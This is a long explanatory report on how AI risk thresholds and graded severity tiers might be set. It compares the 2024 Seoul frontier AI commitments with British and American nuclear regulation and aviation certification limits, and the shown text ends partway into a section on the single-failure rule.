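# Tolerable and intolerable risk: single limits and graded severity tiers in AI risk assessment

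## What are tolerable risk, intolerable risk and severity tiers?

Nobody can remove every chance that an AI system will cause harm, so the people who build and regulate these systems need a rule for how much risk is too much. Risk specialists call a risk tolerable if the rule permits it and intolerable if it does not. In May 2024, at a summit hosted by the UK and South Korea in Seoul, 16 AI companies used this vocabulary in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge about their most capable general-purpose models. The companies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).

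In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It also promised to explain how it chose the thresholds, check whether a model had crossed one, and monitor how close the model was to crossing one. It would continue developing or deploying a model only if it judged that the risk left after safeguards would stay below the thresholds, and would not develop or deploy the model at all if no safeguard could keep the risk below them.

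This wording specifies what happens at the boundary but almost nothing below it. It does not settle whether a company whose model falls just under the boundary can release it and do nothing more, or owes the public further work on safety. The companies' promise to monitor how close a model is to a breach suggests a more graded approach, but they did not say what anyone should do when a model is close. Is one boundary enough, or does a decision-maker need several, each with its own response?

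Experts tend to oppose a single risk threshold but do not agree on what should replace it. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that there should be a single risk threshold for unacceptable risks averaged −0.67, the third-lowest score in the survey. About a quarter of participants were neutral on having two tiers, and about a quarter on having more than two. The low score is also ambiguous, because some respondents may have objected to any single threshold and others only to using the same one for every kind of harm.

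### Risk and the rule for accepting it

The standards bodies ISO and IEC define the basic terms in *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, a manual for people who write product-safety standards. It defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and harm as injury to people or damage to property or the environment. The probability depends on how exposed people are to a danger, whether the dangerous event happens, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the damage. Risk managers also call this probability "likelihood", though statisticians give the two words different meanings.

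In everyday speech, people tend to leave likelihood out of the definition of risk. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives the example of people watching a steeplechaser gallop at a high fence. They call it risky because a fall would be nasty, even if a fall is not especially probable.

Inherent risk is the risk before safeguards are applied, and residual risk is what remains afterward. The Seoul pledge concerns residual risk. AI developers increasingly use a third measure, marginal risk, which is the risk a system adds to a chosen baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that developers use very different baselines, including human performance, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. If the baseline moves as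 new models are released, each model can add very little risk while total risk keeps rising.

An acceptance criterion is a rule for accepting or refusing a risk. It is set beforehand because a company that picks its limit after seeing the test results can pick one that its model passes. Guide 51 makes the criterion part of a repeated process. The assessor identifies the likely users, the intended use and the foreseeable misuse, lists the hazards, estimates the risk from each and compares it with the tolerable level. If the risk is too high, the designer reduces it and the assessor repeats the assessment. The process ends only when the risk is tolerable. This is a single-line design because one limit separates tolerable from intolerable risk.

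### "Tolerable" and "acceptable"

Guide 51 defines tolerable risk as the level of risk that people accept in a particular setting, given "the current values of society". A note treats "acceptable risk" and "tolerable risk" as synonyms. A committee writing a standard can derive the tolerable level from society's values, from a balance between absolute safety and what engineers can achieve, from the demands on the product, or from cost and fitness for purpose. The committee should review the level when new knowledge or technology makes a safer product affordable.

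The British regulator HSE wrote in 1988 that "'Tolerability' does not mean 'acceptability'". Tolerating a risk means living with it for some benefit, confident that someone is controlling it properly, while keeping it under review and reducing it further where possible, whereas accepting a risk means taking it "pretty well as it is". HSE kept this distinction in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which extended its approach beyond nuclear power, and added that society as a whole can tolerate a risk that some of its members would never agree to bear.

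Other fields are just as divided. Billarand (2021), in *ISO/IEC Standard 53-940 Guide 51*, pointed out the ISO usage to a workshop of radiation-protection specialists. Their international commission had adopted in 1991 a model with separate unacceptable, tolerable and acceptable levels. In a glossary published by O'Reilly, a 2008 Norwegian standard's definition of *acceptable* risk nearly matches the ISO and IEC definition of *tolerable* risk. The same glossary gives NASA's definition, under which a risk is acceptable once the programme, its governing authority and its customers agree that the risk needs no further specific mitigation.

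The two usages give the Seoul pledge different meanings. Under Guide 51, a risk that is not intolerable is acceptable and needs no further reduction, but under HSE's usage it may be only tolerable, in which case the company must keep reducing it. The pledge contains no definition. The closest it comes is a promise to identify additional safeguards "as needed to ensure risks remain below the pre-defined thresholds". This requires a company only to stay below the thresholds, which fits Guide 51 better than HSE.

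### Scale, tier and decision

People discussing "levels" of risk often fail to distinguish severity scales, risk tiers and acceptance decisions. A severity scale ranks harms by how bad they would be, regardless of how likely they are. For example, a scale might define "major" harm as losses of $100 million or more. A 30% chance of losing that much and a one-in-a-million chance would both fall under "major", although they call for different responses. A risk tier is a range of risk based on both severity and likelihood, with a response fixed in advance. An acceptance decision is a yes-or-no decision about whether to accept a risk.

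Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, outline four tiers for advanced AI: "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable". Some safeguards would apply to any system in a given tier, and others would be used to move a system into a lower tier. If no safeguard brings the risk to an acceptable level, the developer should not deploy the system.

They also illustrate how likelihood and severity trade off. An 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the insignificant harm and a 5% chance of the serious one might both be unacceptable. Suppose a single level of expected harm (probability multiplied by severity) separates acceptable cases from unacceptable ones. The cut-off probability then lies between 0.85 and 0.95 for the insignificant harm and between 0.01 and 0.05 for the serious one. Because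 the two harms have equal expected harm at their cut-offs, the serious harm must be between 17 (0.85 ÷ 0.05) and 95 (0.95 ÷ 0.01) times as severe as the insignificant one.

Caputo and colleagues made these percentages up for illustration, but anyone who draws real tiers also has to judge how much worse one harm is than another, whether or not they write that judgement down. Representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries discussed thresholds with AI developers at the AI Action Summit. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, participants acknowledged that thresholds involve many value judgements, which precise probabilities can conceal.

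Tiers can include a single line for yes-or-no decisions. For example, a company might grade possible harms on five levels of severity, combine each grade with a likelihood, sort the results into four tiers and refuse to release anything in the top tier. The lower edge of that tier is then a single line. A single line alone treats all permitted systems the same, while tiers also distinguish systems that pass easily from those that barely pass, and treat them differently.

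### One fraud risk in four designs

In an invented example, a company wants to release a voice assistant that criminals could use for telephone fraud. Its analysts estimate that, with safeguards on, there is a 4% chance per year that criminals using the assistant will add at least $100 million to fraud losses. This risk is residual because it remains with the safeguards on, and marginal because the estimate includes only the added losses.

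Fraud is a realistic example. 9to5Mac reported that Meta's first safety framework listed fully automated scams causing widespread harm among its catastrophic outcomes, alongside the spread of biological weapons.

The table puts the assistant through four designs. The limits, categories and responses in it are as invented as the 4%.

| Design | How the fraud risk fits in | What the decision-maker learns |
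|---|---|---|
| Single line | The limit is a 5% yearly chance of $100 million or more in added losses. At 4%, the risk is tolerable. | Release is allowed. Whether more safeguards would be worthwhile remains open. |
| Three-region scheme | Above 5% is intolerable and below 0.1% is broadly acceptable. At 4%, the risk falls in the middle region. | Release is allowed only once further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. |
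| Risk matrix | Severity is "major" ($100 million or more) and likelihood is "unlikely" (1% to 10%). The cell where they meet has a "medium" rating. | A senior manager must sign off and review the fraud figures every quarter. |
| Ladder of capability thresholds | Tests show that the assistant can hold a live call in a cloned voice (rung 2) but cannot run a whole scam unaided (rung 3). | Rung 2 safeguards must be in place, such as identity checks on customers. The size of the expected loss remains unknown. |

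The middle region of the three-region scheme comes with a duty to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which HSE took from British safety law and built into its scheme for nuclear power stations. In the fraud case, for instance, the company would have to play an audible warning at the start of every synthetic call if the warning were cheap and prevented many scams, even though 4% is already under the upper limit.

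If the estimate rises from 4% to 9%, the single line and the three-region scheme both rule out the assistant. Its rating in the matrix stays the same because 9% is still "unlikely". Such coarseness is a known fault of matrices. Its place on the ladder also stays the same, because its capabilities have not changed. If the estimate instead falls to 2%, the outcome changes only under the three-region scheme, where the company can justify spending less on reducing the risk because there is less of it left to remove.

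The company might also keep a safety margin, a gap below the limit that allows for error in its analysts' estimate. With a working limit of 2.5% instead of 5%, it would refuse the original assistant under the single line too.

### Risk thresholds, capability thresholds and red lines

The Seoul pledge lets companies define their thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use the system, or other factors. Two companies can therefore both keep the pledge but set limits that can't be compared with each other.

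A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, like the 5% figure in the fraud case. It directly addresses what people care about, but applying it requires someone to estimate the risk. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes such limits as hard to implement reliably for biological harms, because future risks are complex and uncertain.

A capability threshold is a limit on what a model can do. Developers use it as a stand-in for risk because they can test a model's abilities before release. However, Ziosi and colleagues argue that capabilities mostly show that a harm is possible and don't account for the conditions in which the model is used. For example, the same voice assistant is more dangerous where banks transfer money instantly than where they hold large payments for a day, but testing the assistant alone would not reveal this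 difference.

Writers also use the term in different ways. Schuett and colleagues define a capability threshold by a capability together with adequate safeguards for it, and warn that others mean the capability alone and treat safeguards as the response to crossing it. Companies also attach different consequences to crossing a threshold. Ziosi and colleagues describe Meta's thresholds as tripwires, with outcomes such as "do not release", while Anthropic and OpenAI use theirs as ladders, where each step triggers particular safety and security standards.

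One way to combine risk thresholds and capability thresholds is to decide first how much risk is unacceptable and then work out which capabilities would probably produce it. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, experts outside the private sector tended to favour this approach (an average of 0.70), while private-sector experts were close to neutral (−0.08).

A red line is stricter than either. Schuett and colleagues use the term for capabilities that are unacceptable whatever safeguards a developer adds, though they note that no definition is universally accepted. A few respondents to their public consultation proposed self-replication, an AI system's ability to copy itself, as a red line. Others use the term more loosely. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, welcomed the Seoul thresholds as "red lines" beyond which development would be too dangerous "without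 adequate mitigation". Those thresholds don't meet the strict definition, because a company that adds adequate safeguards may go ahead.

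## How did nuclear regulators decide what is tolerable?

The companies that signed the Seoul pledge promised to stay below their thresholds but did not say what they owe the public once they are below them. British nuclear regulators answered the same question in the 1980s with a legal duty to keep reducing the risk. American regulators considered a similar design for reactor accidents, dropped most of it, and adopted a numerical goal instead of a limit. Both countries took their numbers largely from risks that people already live with.

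### The British limits

In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield reported on his public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station planned for the Suffolk coast. He recommended that HSE "formulate and publish guidelines on the tolerable levels of individual and social risk". Until then, HSE recalled, people tended to let experts judge the size of industrial risks, and some of those experts thought that public discussion would only provoke objections. HSE published its response in 1988 and revised it in 1992, after Michael Barnes QC examined it at a second public inquiry, into a nuclear station at Hinkley Point.

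HSE found out what risks people already put up with and set its thresholds close to them. All of its figures are one person's chance of dying in a year.

| Yearly risk of death | What HSE used it for | What HSE compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that a worker should bear for any large part of a working life | The riskier jobs in risky industries, such as work at the coalface |
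| 1 in 10,000 | The most that any member of the public should bear from a large industrial plant | The average risk of dying in a traffic accident |
| 1 in 100,000 | A benchmark for new nuclear power stations | Barnes's proposal for Hinkley Point |
| 1 in 1 million | The broadly acceptable level | The risk of electrocution at home |

The figure for workers has the firmest basis. HSE found that a risk of about 1 in 1,000 was the most that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and small groups such as helicopter pilots, divers and demolition workers faced more. For the public, HSE judged that the limit had to be at least ten times lower. It used traffic risk only to check this limit, remarking afterwards that the two were "as it happens" equal.

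People may put up with a risk because they have no better choice, so their existing behaviour does not necessarily show what they find tolerable. HSE partly conceded this, writing that the same 1-in-1,000 chance from two different hazards does not mean the same thing to everyone, and that people demand far lower levels of risk when others impose it on them.

The comparisons also count all deaths equally. A fatal accident typically shortens life by about 35 years, while a cancer caused by radiation in mid-life typically shortens it by about 15. HSE calculated that correcting for this would mean counting a radiation death as 15/35, or about 0.43, of an accidental one. It left the correction out of its main comparisons, which therefore somewhat overstate the danger from radiation.

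Barnes had wanted 1 in 100,000 as the limit for the public at Hinkley Point. HSE refused to apply that limit to every industrial plant, but adopted it as a benchmark for new nuclear stations because their designers could broadly achieve it. Such a benchmark lets a regulator require more of new plants as technology improves, without declaring older ones intolerable.

These numbers set the boundaries between the three regions: the limits for workers and the public are the top of the middle region, and 1 in 1 million is the bottom. HSE estimated that most people living near a modern nuclear station faced a risk of about 1 in 1 million, which is the lower boundary.

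HSE's 2001 document, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, applied the same figures for workers, the public and broadly acceptable risk to other industries, so *Tolerability* became a general British doctrine. More than 150 organisations and individuals commented on the draft, and HSE reported that none of them identified an area where the criteria would cause difficulties. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, a paper on the draft, extended the three regions to risks that nobody can quantify.

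### ALARP and gross disproportion

The ALARP duty in the middle region is older than the regions. In 1949 the Court of Appeal decided *Edwards v National Coal Board*, in which a miner had died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The Board argued that shoring up every roadway in its mines would cost too much, but it lost. Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible", so an employer need not do everything that engineers could do. But the employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and is excused only by showing a gross disproportion between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

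Parliament put the phrase "reasonably practicable" at the centre of the 1974 Health and Safety at Work Act. HSE explained that the law lets employers consider the cost of a precaution but requires them to err on the side of safety. The higher the risk, the more they must spend, proportionately, to reduce it. Just under the limit, they must make a considerable effort even for a marginal reduction, but near the bottom of the tolerable region it may not be worth spending anything.

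The court never said how large a disproportion has to be before it is gross. HSE suggested multipliers in its evidence to the Sizewell B inquiry: costs of up to three times the benefit for risks to workers, twice the benefit for low risks to the public, and ten times for high ones.

Suppose a plant has 100 neighbours, each with an 8-in-100,000 chance per year of dying because of it, which is just under the limit for the public. A new filter would halve the risk and last 25 years, so it would prevent 100 × 0.00004 × 25 = 0.1 deaths. If the government values preventing a death at £2 million, the filter's benefit is £200,000. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the filter if it cost £1 million. Under ALARP, with a multiplier of ten, the operator would have to buy it because it costs less than £2 million.

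If each neighbour's risk is instead only 8 in a million, halving it prevents 0.01 deaths, a benefit worth £20,000. With a multiplier of two, the operator must pay up to £40,000. The required spending falls fiftyfold when the risk falls tenfold, because the benefit and the multiplier both shrink.

The first filter costs £10 million for each death it prevents, five times the government's official value for preventing a death. An economist could fairly object that the same money would save more lives elsewhere. The best answer is probably that the neighbours did not choose the risk and the operator profits from it. Uncertainty in the estimate is another reason to lean towards safety, although it doesn't obviously justify a multiplier of ten rather than four.

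### Accidents that kill many people

Limits on individual risk do not determine how often a country should tolerate a disaster. A plant can pose a very low risk to each neighbour and still, very rarely, kill hundreds of people at once. HSE called the risk of such accidents societal risk. Ideally, it thought, an analyst would add up the deaths, the lost land and power, and the political shock from each possible accident, weight them by the accident's probability, and compare the "total detriment" from all accidents with the benefits of nuclear power. HSE did not think anyone could do this yet.

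HSE picked a reference accident, one that would eventually kill between 100 and 1,000 people, and looked for disasters of similar gravity that Britain already guarded against. After safety improvements, the industrial installations on Canvey Island in the Thames had about a 1-in-5,000 chance per year of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties. The designers of the Thames Barrier had to keep the yearly chance of a freak tide overtopping it below 1 in 1,000. HSE inferred that a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 was perhaps the most that society would tolerate for a major disaster it could hardly avoid, and that people might reasonably demand a lower risk from nuclear power, since they could refuse it.

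In 1988 HSE had also suggested a limit of one considerable accident in 10,000 years for a whole programme of modern reactors. It dropped this limit in 1992 because governments would decide on stations one at a time and nobody knew how risky future designs would be. It kept a limit for each plant. A limit for each plant is easier to apply, but HSE itself had pointed out that the total risk from all the plants is what matters. Together, twenty plants that each meet the limit have about twenty times the risk of one.

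In its 2001 document, HSE set a firmer limit, treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency at a single major industrial installation is above 1 in 5,000 per year.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which has since taken over nuclear safety from HSE, is stricter. It also inherited the Safety Assessment Principles, guidance for inspectors that HSE first published in 1979. For each kind of harm, they now give a basic safety level, which a new plant should at least meet, and a much lower basic safety objective. EDF Energy's *Review of PSA Results*, part of the safety case for a new reactor design, states that the objective corresponds to HSE's broadly acceptable region.

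ONR sets the level at 1 in 10,000 per year and the objective at 1 in a million for the risk that accidents at a site will kill any one person outside it. The figures for accidents that kill 100 or more people, immediately or eventually, are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. ONR also sets stricter targets for higher radiation doses. The level for accidents that give someone off the site between 10 and 100 millisieverts is at most one in 100 years at a facility, and for doses above 1,000 millisieverts it is at most one in 10,000 years.

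Some regulators draw a line on a graph instead of setting a single point. The line shows the highest frequency they will tolerate for accidents that kill at least one person, at least ten, at least 100, and so on. Specialists call it a criterion FN-line, for frequency and number. Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander criticized the practice in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (1997). A system fails if the curve of its own accident frequencies crosses the line anywhere. They argued that the verdict can therefore depend on one extreme feature of the curve and not on the risk as a whole, which leads to decisions that a consistent decision-maker would not make.

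To illustrate the problem, suppose the line allows accidents with at least N deaths at a frequency of 0.01/N per year. Plant A can have only one kind of accident, which would kill 100 people and has a 1.1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. It fails because the line allows only 1 in 10,000. Plant B sits exactly on the line for every number of deaths from 1 to 100, so it passes. Yet plant A causes an average of 0.011 deaths per year, while plant B causes 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/100), or about 0.052, almost five times as many. Plant B is also nearly as likely to kill 100 people at once.

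Evans and Verlander preferred to score how bad each accident would be (its disutility), multiply that score by the accident's probability and add up the results. Society could still give extra weight to large accidents, but it would do so openly and consistently.

HSE had already agreed in 1992 that total detriment was the proper measure in theory, but said a reference accident was the only procedure available while nobody could estimate the total. It also wanted regulators to keep the full table of outcomes and probabilities even if someone did produce a total, because a single sum doesn't show what went into it. These are good reasons to use a reference accident as a prompt for closer study. They don't justify using the FN-line as a final verdict, because plant B is also worse than plant A on any sensible reading of the full table.

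### The American safety goals

American law requires "adequate protection" of the public from nuclear power, but Congress left regulators to decide what that means. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, an advisory committee urged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to set numerical safety goals. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history the NRC published in 2025, describes what happened to that proposal.

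The committee's trial proposal of 1980 looked a lot like the later British scheme. Each rule set an upper limit, above which a plant would be refused, and a lower goal. Operators would also have to make any further risk reductions that were cost-effective. To set the numbers for risk to society as a whole, the committee used coal as its benchmark. Pollution from a coal plant would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. The committee therefore proposed to refuse any nuclear plant that would cause more than 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output, and set a goal of fewer than two.

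It also gave large accidents extra weight by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, much as Evans and Verlander would later allow. An accident that killed 100 people at once would count as about 251 deaths (100^1.2).

The NRC's final policy kept little of this. The 1982 draft still called for societal risks to be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), the American counterpart of ALARP, and applied a cost-benefit test to improvements beyond the numerical guidelines. In 1983 the Commission removed the ALARA wording from the goals and decided that a plant meeting all the goals needed no further cost-benefit analysis. The final policy, from 1986, has two qualitative goals. Nuclear power should add no significant risk to the life and health of individuals, and its risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways of generating electricity.

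Regulators use two numerical objectives to judge whether plants meet these goals. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. An earlier version used 50 miles for cancer, which would have lowered the average by including distant residents, who would receive low doses.

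Accidents of all kinds killed about 5 in every 10,000 Americans per year, and 0.1% of that is 5 in 10 million. The cancer objective is 2 in a million, which implies a background rate of about 2 in 1,000. The Commission chose 0.1% because it was low enough that people near a plant would have no special concern. It added that a risk above that level would not necessarily be significant, so the number does not mark where intolerable risk begins.

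A risk of 5 in 10 million is too small to observe, and to calculate it an analyst has to trace an accident from the first equipment failure to the exposure of people living nearby. The NRC therefore looked for limits that applied more directly to the reactor. It settled fairly easily on a chance of severe core damage of less than 1 in 10,000 per year. A hundred reactors that just met this limit would have one such accident per century on average.

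The other working limit was much harder to define. In 1986 the Commission proposed that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but it didn't say what counted as large. Its staff spent years trying to define the term. In 1993 they reported that any definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was meant to stand in for, and the Commission let them stop. By 1997 the staff were using large *early* release, meaning a major escape before people nearby can effectively evacuate, with a guideline of 1 in 100,000 per year. They used existing risk studies to calculate this figure as the level needed to meet the objective on prompt deaths. A simple substitute limit can therefore differ greatly from the risk it represents, which the NRC discovered only by calculating both.

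The Commission also refused to turn the goals into licensing limits. It judged in 1990 that the calculations were still too uncertain for that, even though the plants it had sampled did better than the health objectives. The NRC uses the goals to test whether its regulations are good enough in general, and it presumes that a plant that complies with the regulations gives adequate protection. To demand more of an existing plant, the NRC must show a substantial gain in safety that justifies the cost. An American operator could therefore refuse to buy the £1 million filter in the example above, which a British operator would have to buy.

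The Commission has no goal for contaminated land. Its staff raised the subject after Chernobyl and again after the 2011 Fukushima accident, but in 2013 the Commission chose only to update its guidance on cost-benefit analysis. It insisted that economic consequences should not have the same regulatory standing as public health and safety. If people evacuated in time, a severe accident could therefore leave a region uninhabitable and count against the numerical objectives only through the cancers it caused.

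### Green, white, yellow and red

The goals concern whole plants and whole bodies of regulation. For day-to-day faults, such as a pump that a crew has maintained badly, the NRC introduced a graded system in 2000. Its inspectors estimate how much a fault raised the plant's yearly chance of core damage, or of a large early release, and give the finding a colour. (The International Nuclear Event Scale, by contrast, ranks events for the public after they happen.)

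| Colour | Added yearly chance of core damage | Added yearly chance of large early release | Typical response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 1 in 1 million | Below 1 in 10 million | The operator corrects the fault, and routine inspections continue. |
| White | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | The NRC makes an extra inspection to check that the operator has found the cause. |
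| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | A broader inspection looks for the same weakness elsewhere in the plant. |
| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | Above 1 in 100,000 | The NRC examines the whole plant and its management, and may issue orders. |

Each band is ten times higher than the one before it. The red band starts at the figure the NRC uses for core damage from all causes combined, so a single red fault adds at least as much risk as the NRC allows in total. Findings also accumulate, and several white ones can trigger the same response as a yellow one. If the NRC judges a plant's overall performance unacceptable, it goes beyond the last column of responses and does not let the plant operate.

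This system lets the NRC act long before a plant becomes intolerable, and operators know in advance how the NRC will respond to each colour. But inspectors cannot express a poor evacuation plan or a gap in security as an added chance of core damage, so they grade these with separate procedures that depend much more on judgement. A yellow finding in one area equals a yellow finding in another only because the NRC has decided to treat them alike. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a rule that would reform safety oversight along with licensing and siting, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026).

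### The 2026 proposal to drop ALARA

American regulators dropped ALARA from their accident goals in 1983 but kept it in the rules on everyday exposure to radiation. Those rules set fixed limits, generally 1 millisievert per year for members of the public and 50 for workers, and require operators to keep doses as far below them as is reasonably achievable. The reasoning comes from the linear no-threshold model, in which the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose. If the model is right, even a dose just under the limit carries some risk and is worth reducing when that is cheap.

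On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the NRC to reconsider the model and ALARA, and specifically to consider "determinate radiation limits". The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that the Department of Energy then removed ALARA from the regulations for its own reactors and those of some contractors. On 1 July 2026 NRC (2026) announced a proposal to remove ALARA from the regulations for the civilian facilities it regulates, while keeping the existing dose limits. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, called the proposal potentially the most significant revision of these standards since 1991.

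McDermott (2026) explained in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* that the NRC would replace ALARA with specific actions required at specific doses, which would become stricter as a worker's dose approaches the limit. This would replace an open-ended duty with tiers of fixed responses. The limits would also become more flexible than the announcement suggests. According to the text of the proposed rule, the NRC would let workers exceed certain annual limits under a planned extension, as long as they stayed within a multi-year limit, and would allow case-by-case variances from the public limits.

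The NRC objects to ALARA because "reasonably achievable" is subjective. Operators cannot be sure when they have done enough, and inspectors may enforce the duty selectively or inconsistently. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying, "What we're eliminating is unnecessary ambiguity." Under the proposed rule, operators could keep their present programmes. The NRC expects the whole package to save the industry about $9.5 million per year.

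The NRC's proposal would continue to use the linear no-threshold model, according to AIP, although the NRC argues that the model can lead to overcautious protection at very low doses. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* objects that the agency has confirmed the model while discarding ALARA, the principle based on it.

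This objection is strong but not decisive. A regulator can believe that every dose carries some risk and still think that an open-ended duty to reduce tiny risks is not worth the effort, which is how HSE treats risks below 1 in a million. But HSE drops the duty only below that level, whereas the NRC would drop it for all doses up to the limit and rely on its fixed actions to keep them down. If those actions are too weak, doses could gradually rise without anyone breaking a rule.

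Public comments closed on 31 August 2026, and the NRC has scheduled the final rule for 17 February 2027, according to a timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026). Until a final rule takes effect, NRC-regulated facilities must keep doses as low as reasonably achievable.

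## How does aviation join a severity scale to a fixed limit?

Aviation regulators begin with severity, whereas British nuclear regulators built their scheme around one person's yearly chance of death. A manufacturer first works out how bad a failure would be, and that severity determines how often the regulator will allow the failure to happen.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) apply nearly identical versions of this rule to large passenger aircraft. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) is guidance for manufacturers on how to comply. The rule covers "failure conditions", which are the states of the aircraft that result from one or more failures. For example, a burst pipe is a failure, and the resulting loss of braking is a failure condition.

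### Five categories and one line

The manufacturer lists what each system does and considers what would happen if the system stopped working or did the wrong thing. It then puts each failure condition into one of five categories by its effects on the aircraft, the pilots and everyone else. Each category above the lowest has a maximum average probability per flight hour, calculated over all the hours that aircraft of that type will fly.

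| Category | Effect of the failure | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Passengers suffer inconvenience at most, as when the in-flight entertainment breaks. | No limit |
| Minor | Safety margins shrink slightly, or the pilots have slightly more to do. | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Safety margins shrink significantly, or the pilots' workload rises significantly. Passengers may be injured. | About 1 in 100,000 |
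| Hazardous | Safety margins shrink greatly, the pilots are too overloaded to do their jobs reliably, or a few people other than the pilots suffer serious or fatal injuries. | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more people die, usually with the loss of the aircraft. | About 1 in 1 billion |

Each limit works as a pass-or-fail test. On the FAA's graph of probability against severity, a single sloping line separates "acceptable" from "unacceptable". A hazardous failure condition passes at a probability of 1 in 20 million and fails at 1 in 1 million. The rule has no general equivalent of HSE's ALARP duty, so a manufacturer that meets the limit generally doesn't have to reduce the risk further.

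The limits are slightly flexible, because the FAA accepts results "on the order of" each one. For catastrophic failures, it may accept up to three times the limit, or 3 in a billion. For minor failures, it does not ask for a calculation, since ordinary industry practice already meets the limit.

The limit becomes 100 times stricter with each severity category above minor. If the limits are meant to keep expected harm constant, regulators are treating a catastrophic failure as 100 times as bad as a hazardous one and 10,000 times as bad as a major one. They do not defend these ratios as a judgement about the value of lives and injuries.

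The category also determines how closely a failure is examined. For a minor failure, a short review of the design is usually enough. For a major one, the manufacturer can often point to similar equipment with a good record. Hazardous and catastrophic failures normally need a detailed analysis that combines engineering judgement with calculated probabilities. A manufacturer that puts a failure in too low a category therefore gets a looser limit and does less of the work that might reveal the mistake.

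### Where one in a billion comes from

EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, from a compilation of European rules and guidance, gives the reasoning behind the strictest limit. Historically, aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes. Aircraft system failures caused about 10% of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators thought it reasonable that new designs should do no worse.

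However, nobody could tell whether a design met this target without analysing all its systems together. Regulators therefore assumed, "arbitrarily" in EASA's word, that an aircraft has about 100 potential catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share of the total:

10⁻⁶ (serious accidents per hour) × 0.1 (share caused by systems) ÷ 100 (failure conditions) = 10⁻⁹

The FAA traces the method to Britain's certification of Concorde in the 1960s. The British authority wanted the combined probability of all catastrophic failures to stay below 1 in 10 million per hour, but found it impractical to analyse every hazard to prove this. Dividing that limit by 100 let engineers check one failure condition at a time. The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982 and still uses the same values.

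Like HSE's limits, the starting figure comes from a risk that people already lived with, but the assumed count of 100 catastrophic failure conditions has no such basis. An aircraft with 300 of these conditions, each exactly at its limit, would have three times the intended total risk. An analyst could also raise the risk allowed for one failure condition by listing it as several.

Even the intended total is a larger risk than "one in a billion" sounds. Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 aircraft, and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, or 75 million hours in all. A single failure condition at the limit would be expected to occur 0.075 times, so it would probably never happen in that fleet. But 100 such conditions would be expected to cause 7.5 accidents. For a passenger who flies 10 hours a year, the yearly risk from all 100 would be about 1 in a million, which is HSE's broadly acceptable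 level. For a passenger who flies 100 hours a year, it would be about 1 in 100,000.

The FAA keeps the values because aircraft designed under the whole system, including the rules that do not depend on probability, have been acceptably safe in service. It does not treat them as goals for the accident rate. The service record supports the number better than its derivation does, but it doesn't show that the number would work without those other rules.

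### The single-failure rule

A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying, so no manufacturer can test for a one-in-a-billion failure. Engineers instead calculate the probability from the failure rates of individual parts, and the result can be badly wrong if the parts do not fail independently.

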